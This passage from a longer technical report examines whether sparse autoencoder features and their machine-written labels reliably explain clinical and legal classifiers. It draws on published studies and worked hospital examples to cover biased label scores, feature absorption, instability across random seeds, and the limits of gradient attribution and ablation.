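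Detection also includes passages where the feature is inactive, but they barely lower the score when the feature misses cases that fit its label. Assume that the scoring model never misreads a note. It then predicts correctly on about 97 percent of the active notes. Of the 938 inactive notes, 40 describe kidney failure, so it wrongly predicts activity on 4 percent of them and is correct on the other 96 percent. With equal numbers of active and inactive notes, the label scores about 96 percent. A much worse feature, active on only 10 of the 100 kidney failure notes and on nothing else, would score about 95 percent. A random inactive note is seldom about kidney failure, so the test rarely includes the cases that would lower the score, and this problem is worse for rarer conditions.

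EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, concedes in a blog post that its scores are "biased toward recall" and that random counterexamples are a weak signal for precision. The group uses these terms the opposite way from the table above because it treats the label, rather than the feature, as the classifier. Its "recall" is the share of active texts that fit the label, which is the feature's precision in the table.

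When a feature misses a case, the decision about a patient can change. In the earlier example, the feature for acute kidney failure contributed 1.8 to a total score of −0.8. If it had failed to activate on that patient's note, the score would have been −2.6 and the predicted risk of death 7 percent instead of 31, well below the threshold for follow-up. Kidney failure would also have been missing from the list shown to the doctor.

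One remedy is to choose harder counterexamples. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that closely resemble the active ones but leave the feature inactive. For a feature labelled "acute kidney failure", one might be a note saying that a patient's creatinine had tripled and he had started dialysis. If the feature is inactive on that note, the label is too broad, and "kidney failure named as a diagnosis" might be closer. Ma and colleagues report that existing methods tend to produce overly broad labels and to overlook features that respond to several unrelated things. They find that writing labels in separate components and revising them repeatedly improves the labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected active examples, and moderately supported if it predicts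 activity on unseen texts. For stronger support, they require hard counterexamples and a label that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

CAST requires three labelling runs to agree. This protects against random variation in the labelling model, but all three runs may produce the same wrong label if the examples are misleading.

The label can also name the wrong property even though it fits every example. Texts that contain step-by-step reasoning also tend to contain words such as "therefore", so a feature that only tracks those words could easily be labelled "reasoning". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing for this by inserting tokens into texts and having a language model search for counterexamples. The same tests would suit a feature that responds to the word "nephrology" but is labelled "kidney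 failure".

### What happened with neurons

Researchers had similar trouble labelling single neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, these were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Anyone who used only one collection would have found a clear label, but a different one depending on the collection. Across four collections, the neurons they examined had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

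They ran the same exercise on directions chosen at random, which nobody would expect to mean anything. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82 percent of the sets of top sentences for these directions, compared with 80 percent for neurons and 14 percent for sentences picked at random. The researchers attribute this partly to sentences with similar content lying close together in activation space, so that the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A striking pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the direction.

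*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some parts fixed at random values get an average label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high average score is therefore not much evidence that training has found the concepts the model uses, though individual labels can still accurately describe when a feature is active.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6 percent with the best label scores. For each label, another model listed words and phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The neurons were active on 64 percent of these sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which each neuron was active, and only 50 percent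 of it fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, the original label scores did not help to identify the better labels (the correlation was −0.1).

They attribute this to the same sampling problem as in the kidney example. For example, a neuron might be active on "2000" but not on "2001", yet be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five passages with the strongest activity and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5 percent. The label would almost certainly get a perfect score, even though the neuron is inactive on half of what the label covers.

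### How often SAE features miss their concept

Paulo and colleagues find that labels for SAE features score significantly higher than labels for neurons. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether the features are also sensitive, meaning that they activate on new passages similar to those that already activate them. They did not use labels, so a bad label could not make a feature look insensitive. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it was active, mostly the ones with the strongest activity. GPT-4.1-mini read these and wrote ten similar passages. The feature's sensitivity was the share of those ten on which it was active.

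Most features had high sensitivity. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. Sensitivity also fell in wider dictionaries across seven other SAE designs. One known cause of missed cases is absorption, in which a specific feature such as "algebra" activates in place of a general one such as "mathematics".

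Some features are much worse than the averages suggest. In one of the million-feature dictionaries, 1,347 of the features tested had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6 percent) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. The doctor can't tell which features these are. A list of twelve features drawn at random from the 1,347 would have about a 53 percent chance of including at least one of the 82.

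Tian and colleagues checked whether the new passages were just bad imitations by having people compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The annotators rated 79 percent of the 62 passages that had failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of other real examples. If people can't tell the texts that activate a feature from the ones that don't, better labels may not fix the problem, because there may be no label people could understand that separates them.

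These figures are probably optimistic for a hospital. Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from that dictionary. They dropped features that were rarely active, which might include those for rare diagnoses, and features that needed more context than a short passage gives. The new passages also closely resemble the originals, whereas doctors may write "AKI", "acute renal failure" or just a creatinine value. In early trials, adding a label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general. A doctor has only the label, so she may expect the feature to cover more than it does.

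### What a feature does to the output

Two features could both activate on mentions of kidney failure, but one could make the model more likely to write "dialysis" next and the other "resolved". A labelling model given only the input text might give both features the same label. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish input-oriented labels, which predict what activates a feature, from output-oriented labels, which predict what the feature contributes to the model's output.

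Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons carry the concepts in their labels through to a model's answer. They had the model complete sentences such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the value of a neuron labelled "years" with its value for a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried these concepts through to the answer.

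Some SAE features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 that leads the model to produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. For such features they propose an *intervention score*. They strengthen a feature while the model generates text, show the result to a second model, and measure how much it raises the probability that the second model assigns to the proposed label. Labels with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so a feature that looks meaningless from its inputs may still have an intelligible effect.

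Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predict these effects from the model's weights, without using any text. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. Liu and Deng apply the same step to the direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ of a single feature:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_j = \text{norm}(\mathbf{d}_j)\,\mathbf{W}_U$$

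Here "norm" is the rescaling the model performs before this step. The largest entries of $\boldsymbol{\ell}_j$ belong to the tokens the feature most directly promotes. For one feature in Gemma 2, these tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

Liu and Deng class a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and, to the model, in meaning, and if its influence is concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models they studied pass. That share depends on cutoffs they chose after inspecting the results by hand. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none pass in the early layers and more than half do in the last, which makes sense because the early layers are far from the output.

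They then checked the predictions by ablation, on passages where the features were most active. They paired each semantic feature with a non-semantic one of matching size that was active at the same position. Removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic one. For semantic features, the list of tokens is therefore a tested prediction about the output. The remaining features may still be useful, since some may affect which earlier words the model attends to, which no list of tokens would reveal.

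Whether a feature's effect on the language model's next token helps explain a classifier depends on how the classifier uses the SAE. If a chat model answers a yes-or-no question about a patient, "yes" and "no" are tokens, so an investigator can measure the feature's effect on them. In an SAE probe, the feature affects the decision only through its weight in the final sum, regardless of its effect on the next token.

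### Whether an expert would draw the same line

The kidney example depends on agreement about which 100 notes describe kidney failure. In practice, somebody has to decide whether to count an episode from five years ago, a suspected case, or a patient whose brother is on dialysis. Suppose 20 of the 60 notes the feature got right describe an old episode that has resolved. Its precision for *current* kidney failure is then 40 out of 62, or 65 percent rather than 97. A scoring model given the label "kidney failure" would probably count all 60 as correct. Huang and colleagues noticed the same problem with even the simple label "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2003. They remark that explanations often need explanations of their own. In law, the factors that courts already weigh partly solve this problem by giving lawyers an expert standard to compare labels with.

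In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), of the health technology company Doctolib, tested labels on medical text, including with doctors. Their system finds passages that answer medical questions. Unlike the SAEs described so far, theirs takes in one vector for a whole question or passage instead of one per token. It has 3,072 features, with 64 active at a time. A small medical language model labelled the features using CURE, a collection drawn from biomedical research articles. The same model then tried to predict from the labels which features would be active on new texts.

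The scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the features' real activity on new texts from CURE, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five collections not used for training or labelling. The labels are therefore still somewhat informative on unfamiliar text, but noticeably less so. A better scoring model might raise all of these correlations, since this one gave low probabilities to most of the pairs it judged. None of the collections consists of hospital notes, which differ more from research articles than some of these collections do.

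Five medical experts did much better. They judged 30 passages, each paired with a feature's label, and their average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the features' activity. They classified 27 passages correctly. In the other three, the feature was active when the experts expected it to be inactive. However, Bouchacourt and Brison had picked the 30 features from the 60 with the best label scores, so the result shows that experts can use the best labels, but not how well they would do with ordinary ones.

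Two of their examples show how individual labels can go wrong. For the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", one active feature is labeled "pandemic impact". The question is not about a pandemic, so the feature perhaps responds to the impact of health problems in general, which would make the label too narrow.

The other question asks what laboratory monitoring newborns on oral retinoids need, and how often. One passage has the answer, which is to test blood lipids and liver function at the start, after one month, and then every three months. A doctor would call that laboratory monitoring, but the passage contains neither word, and the features labelled "laboratory" and "surveillance" both have a strength of zero on it. The system ranked it 23rd, while a passage about acne patients that repeats those words came fourth. Bouchacourt and Brison could use the features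 to work out why the system made this mistake, but they could also read the passage. Someone who saw only the list of active features would have concluded that the passage wasn't about laboratory tests.

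## Would a different autoencoder give a different explanation?

A feature's label can be accurate even if the feature exists in only one SAE's dictionary. Suppose a hospital trains a second SAE on the same language model, fits a new probe, and again gets a 31 percent risk of death for the patient in the worked example. In the first SAE's list of features, part of that risk came from a template heading. The second SAE might have no feature for the heading, so its list would assign the same part of the risk to "palliative care", which appears in the same notes. A doctor would then consider the explanation faulty when reading the first list but medically sound when reading the second.

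A different SAE could give a different explanation. The evidence mostly suggests that good SAEs don't all find a single true set of concepts in the language model, although some features are much more stable than others.

### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes often divide the same concept differently. In *splitting*, a concept with one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one, as when "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma Scope dictionary with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". They don't think this kind of splitting is necessarily a problem, because both features are still easy to identify. But it has a drawback in an SAE probe, because if "acute kidney failure" splits into four causes, each cause gets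 its own weight, estimated from fewer patients.

*Absorption* is worse because it leaves a gap that the label doesn't reveal. Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 for the first letter of various words and looked for features that detect each letter. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and an ordinary probe on the same activations detects the S. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's does, but it was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating this feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the S component from the feature's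 direction.

The SAE's training loss rewards this arrangement. Every time "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true. Suppose the two concepts have directions of length 1 at right angles, and each is present with strength 1. The SAE can represent the activation in two ways:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{d}_{S} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{short}} = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{\mathbf{d}_{S} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

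The first way uses two active features with a total strength of 2, while the second uses one feature, with a strength of about 1.4, whose direction mixes both concepts. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their strengths. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a small SAE trained on four known concepts. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general concept turned off whenever the more specific concept was present.

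"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The paper says its measure probably underestimates the problem because it counts only cases where a single other feature clearly takes over.

In an invented clinical example, a dictionary has a general "infection" feature that is active on pneumonia, urinary infections and infected wounds. Endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves, has its own feature, which has absorbed the general one, so "infection" stays inactive unless other words in the note activate it. A probe gives "infection" a weight of +0.9 but "endocarditis" a weight near zero, because only 15 patients in the training data had it. When only the "endocarditis" feature is active, a dangerous infection adds almost nothing to the probe's score. With more such patients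 in the training data, the probe could learn the missing weight and the prediction would recover, but "infection" would still be missing from the list of features the doctor reads.

Absorption could also weaken CAST's removal of formatting features. If a feature for hospice discharges has absorbed the template heading, subtracting the heading feature leaves some of the heading behind.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

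*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) examines whether a large enough dictionary would give a *canonical* set of features. The paper defines a canonical set as one that is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature breaks down into others.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether SAEs are complete by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. The SAEs had 768 to 98,304 features and were all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. If adding a feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which was now counted twice. The larger dictionaries had both kinds of feature. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart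 in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". So if a concept is missing from a feature list, the dictionary may simply have been too small.

Larger dictionaries have a different fault. They tend to combine several concepts in one feature. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a dictionary with nine can give each coloured shape its own feature, so that each shape activates one feature instead of two. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It decomposed the feature for Albert Einstein into components including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.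 The components accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the feature directions, so the decomposition is far from complete.

Combining two concepts in one feature could produce the two conflicting lists at the start of this section. If the palliative care team always uses the same heading, a large dictionary might have one feature for both the heading and palliative care. A labelling model could reasonably call that feature either "palliative care" or "template heading", and CAST would have to keep both concepts or delete both.

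Leask and colleagues still think SAEs may be useful, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and didn't test very large dictionaries. Their results are evidence against treating a feature list as the model's own vocabulary, but don't show that a classifier built on the list would perform badly.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

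Even with the size fixed, training starts from random numbers that depend on the *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired every feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder template and pairing by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

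Paulo and Belrose found that two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds shared only 42 percent of their features. When they trained seven more, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each and different seeds shared 30 percent.

Shared features had better label scores on average, but many unshared ones were also easy to interpret. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A lawyer using the second dictionary might therefore lack the clear citation feature found in the first.

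Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

The results of a larger experiment are less discouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs of about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature in one SAE had a counterpart with a similar direction in about 75 percent of the other 95. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. By these definitions, 52 percent of the features were stable and 10 percent were unstable. The two studies use different models, SAE sizes and points in the layer, which probably explains much of the gap between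 their results.

The unstable features also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random stable and unstable features, taking four times as many unstable ones because they are active less often. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's ability to predict text, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of labels for unstable features and 11 percent of labels for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88 percent accuracy.

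This is reassuring for a list dominated by stable features. However, the study didn't include a classifier, and a feature that hardly affects general text prediction could have a large weight in a probe for one rare outcome. Unstable features were also active on fewer tokens, so features for rare diagnoses might be unstable more often.

Different seeds produce different unstable features, but as a group these features cover much the same region of activation space, so the instability is not pure noise. Similarly, two people can describe the same places on a map with different numbers if one measures distances north and east and the other measures northeast and northwest. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data, where they knew the true features. Autoencoders recovered the features that had their own independent directions with nearly every seed, but recovered a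 group of features confined to a plane only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

Some results on GPT-2 show that the type of SAE also makes a difference. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
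|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 3.8% | 60% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 2.8% | 72% |

The old L1 design is the most stable but leaves out more of the activation. JumpReLU is more stable than TopK at the same level of reconstruction, though it uses a few more features per token. Longer training helps only up to a point, since about 8 percent of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

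Finding the same feature across several seeds does not by itself validate the feature's meaning, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note. Absorption results from the training loss, so autoencoders trained from different seeds could easily all learn an "infection" feature that misses the same cases.

### Comparisons with random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a harsher test in *Automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained and random transformers* (2025), training SAEs on language models whose weights were still random and which had therefore learned nothing. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the average label scores were similar to those for trained models in several of the settings tested. This can happen because even an untrained model gives different words different vectors, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words. The result is another reason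 not to treat a good label score as evidence of what a model learned, but it doesn't show that a trained model's features reflect nothing it learned.

Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds can distinguish a trained model from a random one. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, even though SAEs on the random model could get high label scores. So training puts something into GPT-2 that independent SAEs repeatedly find.

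*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the SAE instead of the language model. It tests SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with either the encoder templates or the feature directions fixed at their random starting values, or with the directions allowed to move only a limited distance. These restricted SAEs nearly matched normal SAEs on label scores. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for normal SAEs at predicting concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to the language model's output. Their reconstruction was somewhat worse, at 0.79 against 0.85.

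The restricted SAEs are only partly random. Training still adjusts their unrestricted parts, and in the mildest version a direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room to learn a good deal. But since their features predict almost as well as those of fully trained SAEs, an accurate SAE probe is weak evidence that its features are concepts the language model uses.

The same paper also tests SAEs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four designs captured about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, while TopK recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. A hospital therefore can't rely on good reconstruction to show that an SAE has learned features for rare conditions.

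### Small changes to the text

Li and colleagues (2025) found that, even when the SAE stays the same, small changes to the input can alter the concepts it appears to represent. Lamsiyah and colleagues class this work as testing with adversarial inputs, meaning texts chosen to cause trouble, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary typing error would change a feature list in a hospital. The finding matters more in law, where a party who drafts a document may have a reason to influence how a classifier's decision looks to a reviewer. Doctors and lawyers could check for accidental changes by rewording a text without altering its meaning and comparing the feature lists.

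### Nested and medical dictionaries

One response to splitting and absorption is to build the hierarchy of concepts into the SAE. A *Matryoshka* SAE contains several dictionaries, each nested inside a larger one. The first thousand features, for example, have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first four thousand, and so on. If "infection" is in the smallest dictionary and "endocarditis" is only in a larger one, the "infection" feature has to represent endocarditis too, because the smallest dictionary has no other feature for it.

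The Matryoshka design directly addresses the cause of absorption, but it doesn't guarantee the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a Matryoshka SAE was one of three designs that recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the known features. It found slightly more of the moderately common ones but missed some of the most common. HierarchicalTopK, a related design that trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features, had fewer unstable features than TopK in the table above, though its reconstruction was slightly worse.

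Another response is to train the SAE only on the kind of text it will explain. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that a general dictionary uses most of its features on common patterns, leaving few for medicine. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size. On medical text, the medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance. Their example features include "infectious mononucleosis", "hair cells in the auditory system" and "negation or lack of association", while the examples from Gemma Scope include the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

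A doctor would rather read the first list. But the Gemma Scope features have equally high label scores (0.98 for "often"), so the scores don't capture this difference. Not all the medical features are about medicine, either. One responds to "lapse" and is active on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus.

O'Neill and colleagues say that training on one domain reduces key limitations of general SAEs, but they don't measure splitting, absorption or dependence on the seed. About 94 percent of their examples come from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, which are much tidier than hospital notes. They trained on only 49 million tokens. In the GPT-2 experiments, features became more stable as training grew from 10 million tokens towards 10 billion, so a dictionary trained on a small medical collection could be less reproducible than a general one. A hospital would need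 to train several dictionaries with different seeds to check this.

### Reproducing an explanation years later

Suppose the patient's family challenges the hospital's decision six years later, and an auditor has to reconstruct the list the doctor saw. The auditor can do this despite seed dependence if the hospital kept the original SAE. A trained SAE is a fixed set of numbers, so running it again on the same activations gives the same features, with one exception. Small rounding differences between computers could move a feature just over or under its threshold.

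The hospital therefore has to keep the SAE itself, because retraining it with a new seed could replace a large part of the dictionary, even with the same data in the same order. The hospital also needs the exact version of the language model, the original note, the layer, the pooling rule and the probe's weights. It should store the labels as the doctor saw them and the examples behind them, since the labelling model may no longer be available and a newer one might describe the same feature differently.

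Routine upgrades are harder to deal with. If the hospital retrains the SAE on the same language model, an auditor can compare the old and new feature directions to see which old features have close counterparts. Replacing the language model changes the activations too, so the directions can no longer be compared directly. A rule such as "ignore feature 4,127" then has no obvious meaning, and somebody has to test and label the new features from scratch.

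Even if the hospital keeps a complete archive, an expert witness could train another SAE on the same language model and present a different list of features. The hospital would be in a stronger position if it had trained several SAEs at the start and recorded how often each important feature reappeared. Five extra runs would be too few to identify the stable features, because a feature that reappears with 75 percent of seeds has a 24 percent chance of turning up in all five. With twenty extra runs, the chance of it turning up in all of them falls to 0.3 percent. Twenty runs would cost $20,000 to $80,000 at the $1,000 to $4,000 per SAE that Metzger and colleagues estimate. The hospital could also reuse those runs as Gerasimov and colleagues did, by building new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, their dictionaries reconstructed activations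 almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

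## Do the features shown drive the decision?

Even if a hospital can reproduce a patient's feature list years later, it still has to show that those features produced the score. For an SAE probe, the list of contributions already shows this. For CAST, or for a fine-tuned model inspected with an SAE, the hospital has to run experiments on the model.

### Readable information and used information

If a probe accurately predicts kidney failure from a model's activations, the activations contain that information, but the model may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that later layers do not use. Researchers can test for this by removing the information and measuring how the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes early experiments of this kind, called amnesic probing,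 which found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task. Conversely, in image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations that changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count from them.

An SAE probe's contributions don't explain the language model's own answers. The probe's weight of +0.9 for "acute kidney failure" comes from the outcomes of past patients, so it would be the same even if kidney failure had no effect on Gemma 2's answer when the model is asked directly whether the patient will die.

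*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap in medical triage between the hazards that can be detected from a model's activations and those its replies flag. The researchers gave the language model Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short cases, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous. The model's replies flagged 65 of the 144, or 45 percent, while an ordinary probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. The paper puts the gap at 53 percentage points.

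The gap is probably real but smaller than that. An AUC and a share of hazards caught are different quantities, so subtracting one from the other means little. The researchers also searched the replies for keywords, and a better search raised the share from 45 to 73 percent. Hazards were also unevenly distributed, with 132 among the 200 cases written by doctors and only 12 among the 200 real patient messages. A probe that detected only which collection a case came from would therefore have an AUC of about 0.83.

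Basu and colleagues also trained an SAE on one layer and found 3,695 features significantly associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average strength in the hazards the model had caught. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and reversed none of the 65 correct detections, and doubling the strengths made no difference. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But the SAE was poor, with about 1,455 features active per token and only 63,000 training activations, all from the same 400 cases, so the experiment may have been too weak to show an effect. Even so, association with hazards is weak evidence here that a feature affects the model's replies, since the study found thousands of associated features but no evidence that the replies depended on them.

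### Estimating contributions inside another classifier

When the language model makes the decision, an investigator can measure a feature's contribution by ablation. Let $F$ be the part of the classifier above the SAE, which turns the activations of all $T$ tokens into a score $s$. Removing feature $j$ lowers the score by

$$\Delta_j = F(\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_T) - F\big(\mathbf{x}_1 - f_j(\mathbf{x}_1)\,\mathbf{d}_j,\ \dots,\ \mathbf{x}_T - f_j(\mathbf{x}_T)\,\mathbf{d}_j\big)$$

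This takes a separate run of the upper layers for every feature, and a long note can activate thousands. *Gradient attribution* estimates all the contributions at once. The gradient $\mathbf{g}_t = \partial s / \partial \mathbf{x}_t$ is a vector of slopes, one for each number in token $t$'s activation. The slope of the score along the feature's direction is the dot product $\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$. Ablation moves the activation back along that direction by a distance equal to the feature's strength (for a direction of length 1). If the slope stayed the same all the way, the score would fall by strength times slope. Adding up the tokens gives

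$$A_j = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_j(\mathbf{x}_t)\,(\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_j) \approx \Delta_j$$

Suppose the template heading covers two tokens, where the feature has strengths of 2 and 1 and slopes of 0.3 and 0.6. The feature's attribution is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.2. This estimate is called first-order because it uses only the slope at the starting point. It is exact if the upper layers are linear, which is why logistic regression needs no estimate. In a deep network, the slope can change as the feature shrinks, so the estimate may be inexact.

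Mu and Chen use gradient attribution to list the evidence behind each of CAST's predictions. They apply it to the score before it is converted into a probability, because the probability curve is nearly flat close to 0 and 1, where even an important feature would have a tiny gradient. One forward and one backward pass produce attributions for every feature, and the full test set takes about six minutes on a single GPU.

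The estimates were checked against exact ablation on 30 random test notes with predicted probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. The comparison used about 180 features per note, chosen because they were the most active or had the largest attributions. The rank correlation averaged 0.976 and was between 0.970 and 0.986 for the middle half of the notes. The ordinary correlation averaged 0.935, and the mean relative error was 0.38.

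This is good evidence that the method can separate important features from unimportant ones in notes like these, but weaker evidence about the few features a doctor would read. With 180 features, reversing the order of the top ten would lower the rank correlation by only 0.0003. The relative error also makes the size of any one contribution fairly uncertain. Thirty notes would probably include only one or two patients who died, and the check left out the most confident predictions. A hospital could avoid much of this uncertainty by using attribution to pick the top 20 features for each note and then ablating each one to measure its effect exactly, which takes only 20 extra runs.

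### When removing one feature changes nothing

Even exact ablation can be misleading. If the upper layers set the score to the larger of two features, "palliative care" and "template heading", and both have a strength of 3, removing either one alone doesn't change the score.

| Features removed | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | |
| Palliative care | 3 | 0 |
| Template heading | 3 | 0 |
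| Both | 0 | −3 |

An auditor who removes one feature at a time would conclude that neither feature matters. But if another patient's note had the same heading and didn't mention palliative care, the heading alone would produce the full score of 3. Gradient attribution doesn't solve the problem. If "palliative care" had a strength of 3.1, attribution would credit it with 3.1 and the heading with nothing, although removing "palliative care" would lower the score by only 0.1.

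The opposite error occurs when the classifier needs both features. If the score is the *smaller* of the two feature values, removing either feature lowers it by 3, so the two contributions add up to 6, twice the actual score of 3.

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that ablation systematically misses redundant causes like those in the table. He distinguishes them from backup causes, which take over only when the main cause is gone. As of 2024, researchers had found backup causes in language models, but no clear cases in large language models where two active components each fully produced the same effect. Mueller thinks several causes usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. The two-feature example is therefore an extreme case. Partial redundancy is common in neural networks, however, and an SAE can add to it by splitting one concept into several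 similar features.

An auditor could remove features in groups instead, but 180 features form 16,110 pairs and far more groups of three or more. The auditor would therefore have to choose groups by meaning, such as all the formatting features. Mueller also recommends testing on varied texts and switching components on where they are normally inactive. In the example, adding the heading to a note with neither feature would raise the score from 0 to 3 and expose the problem.

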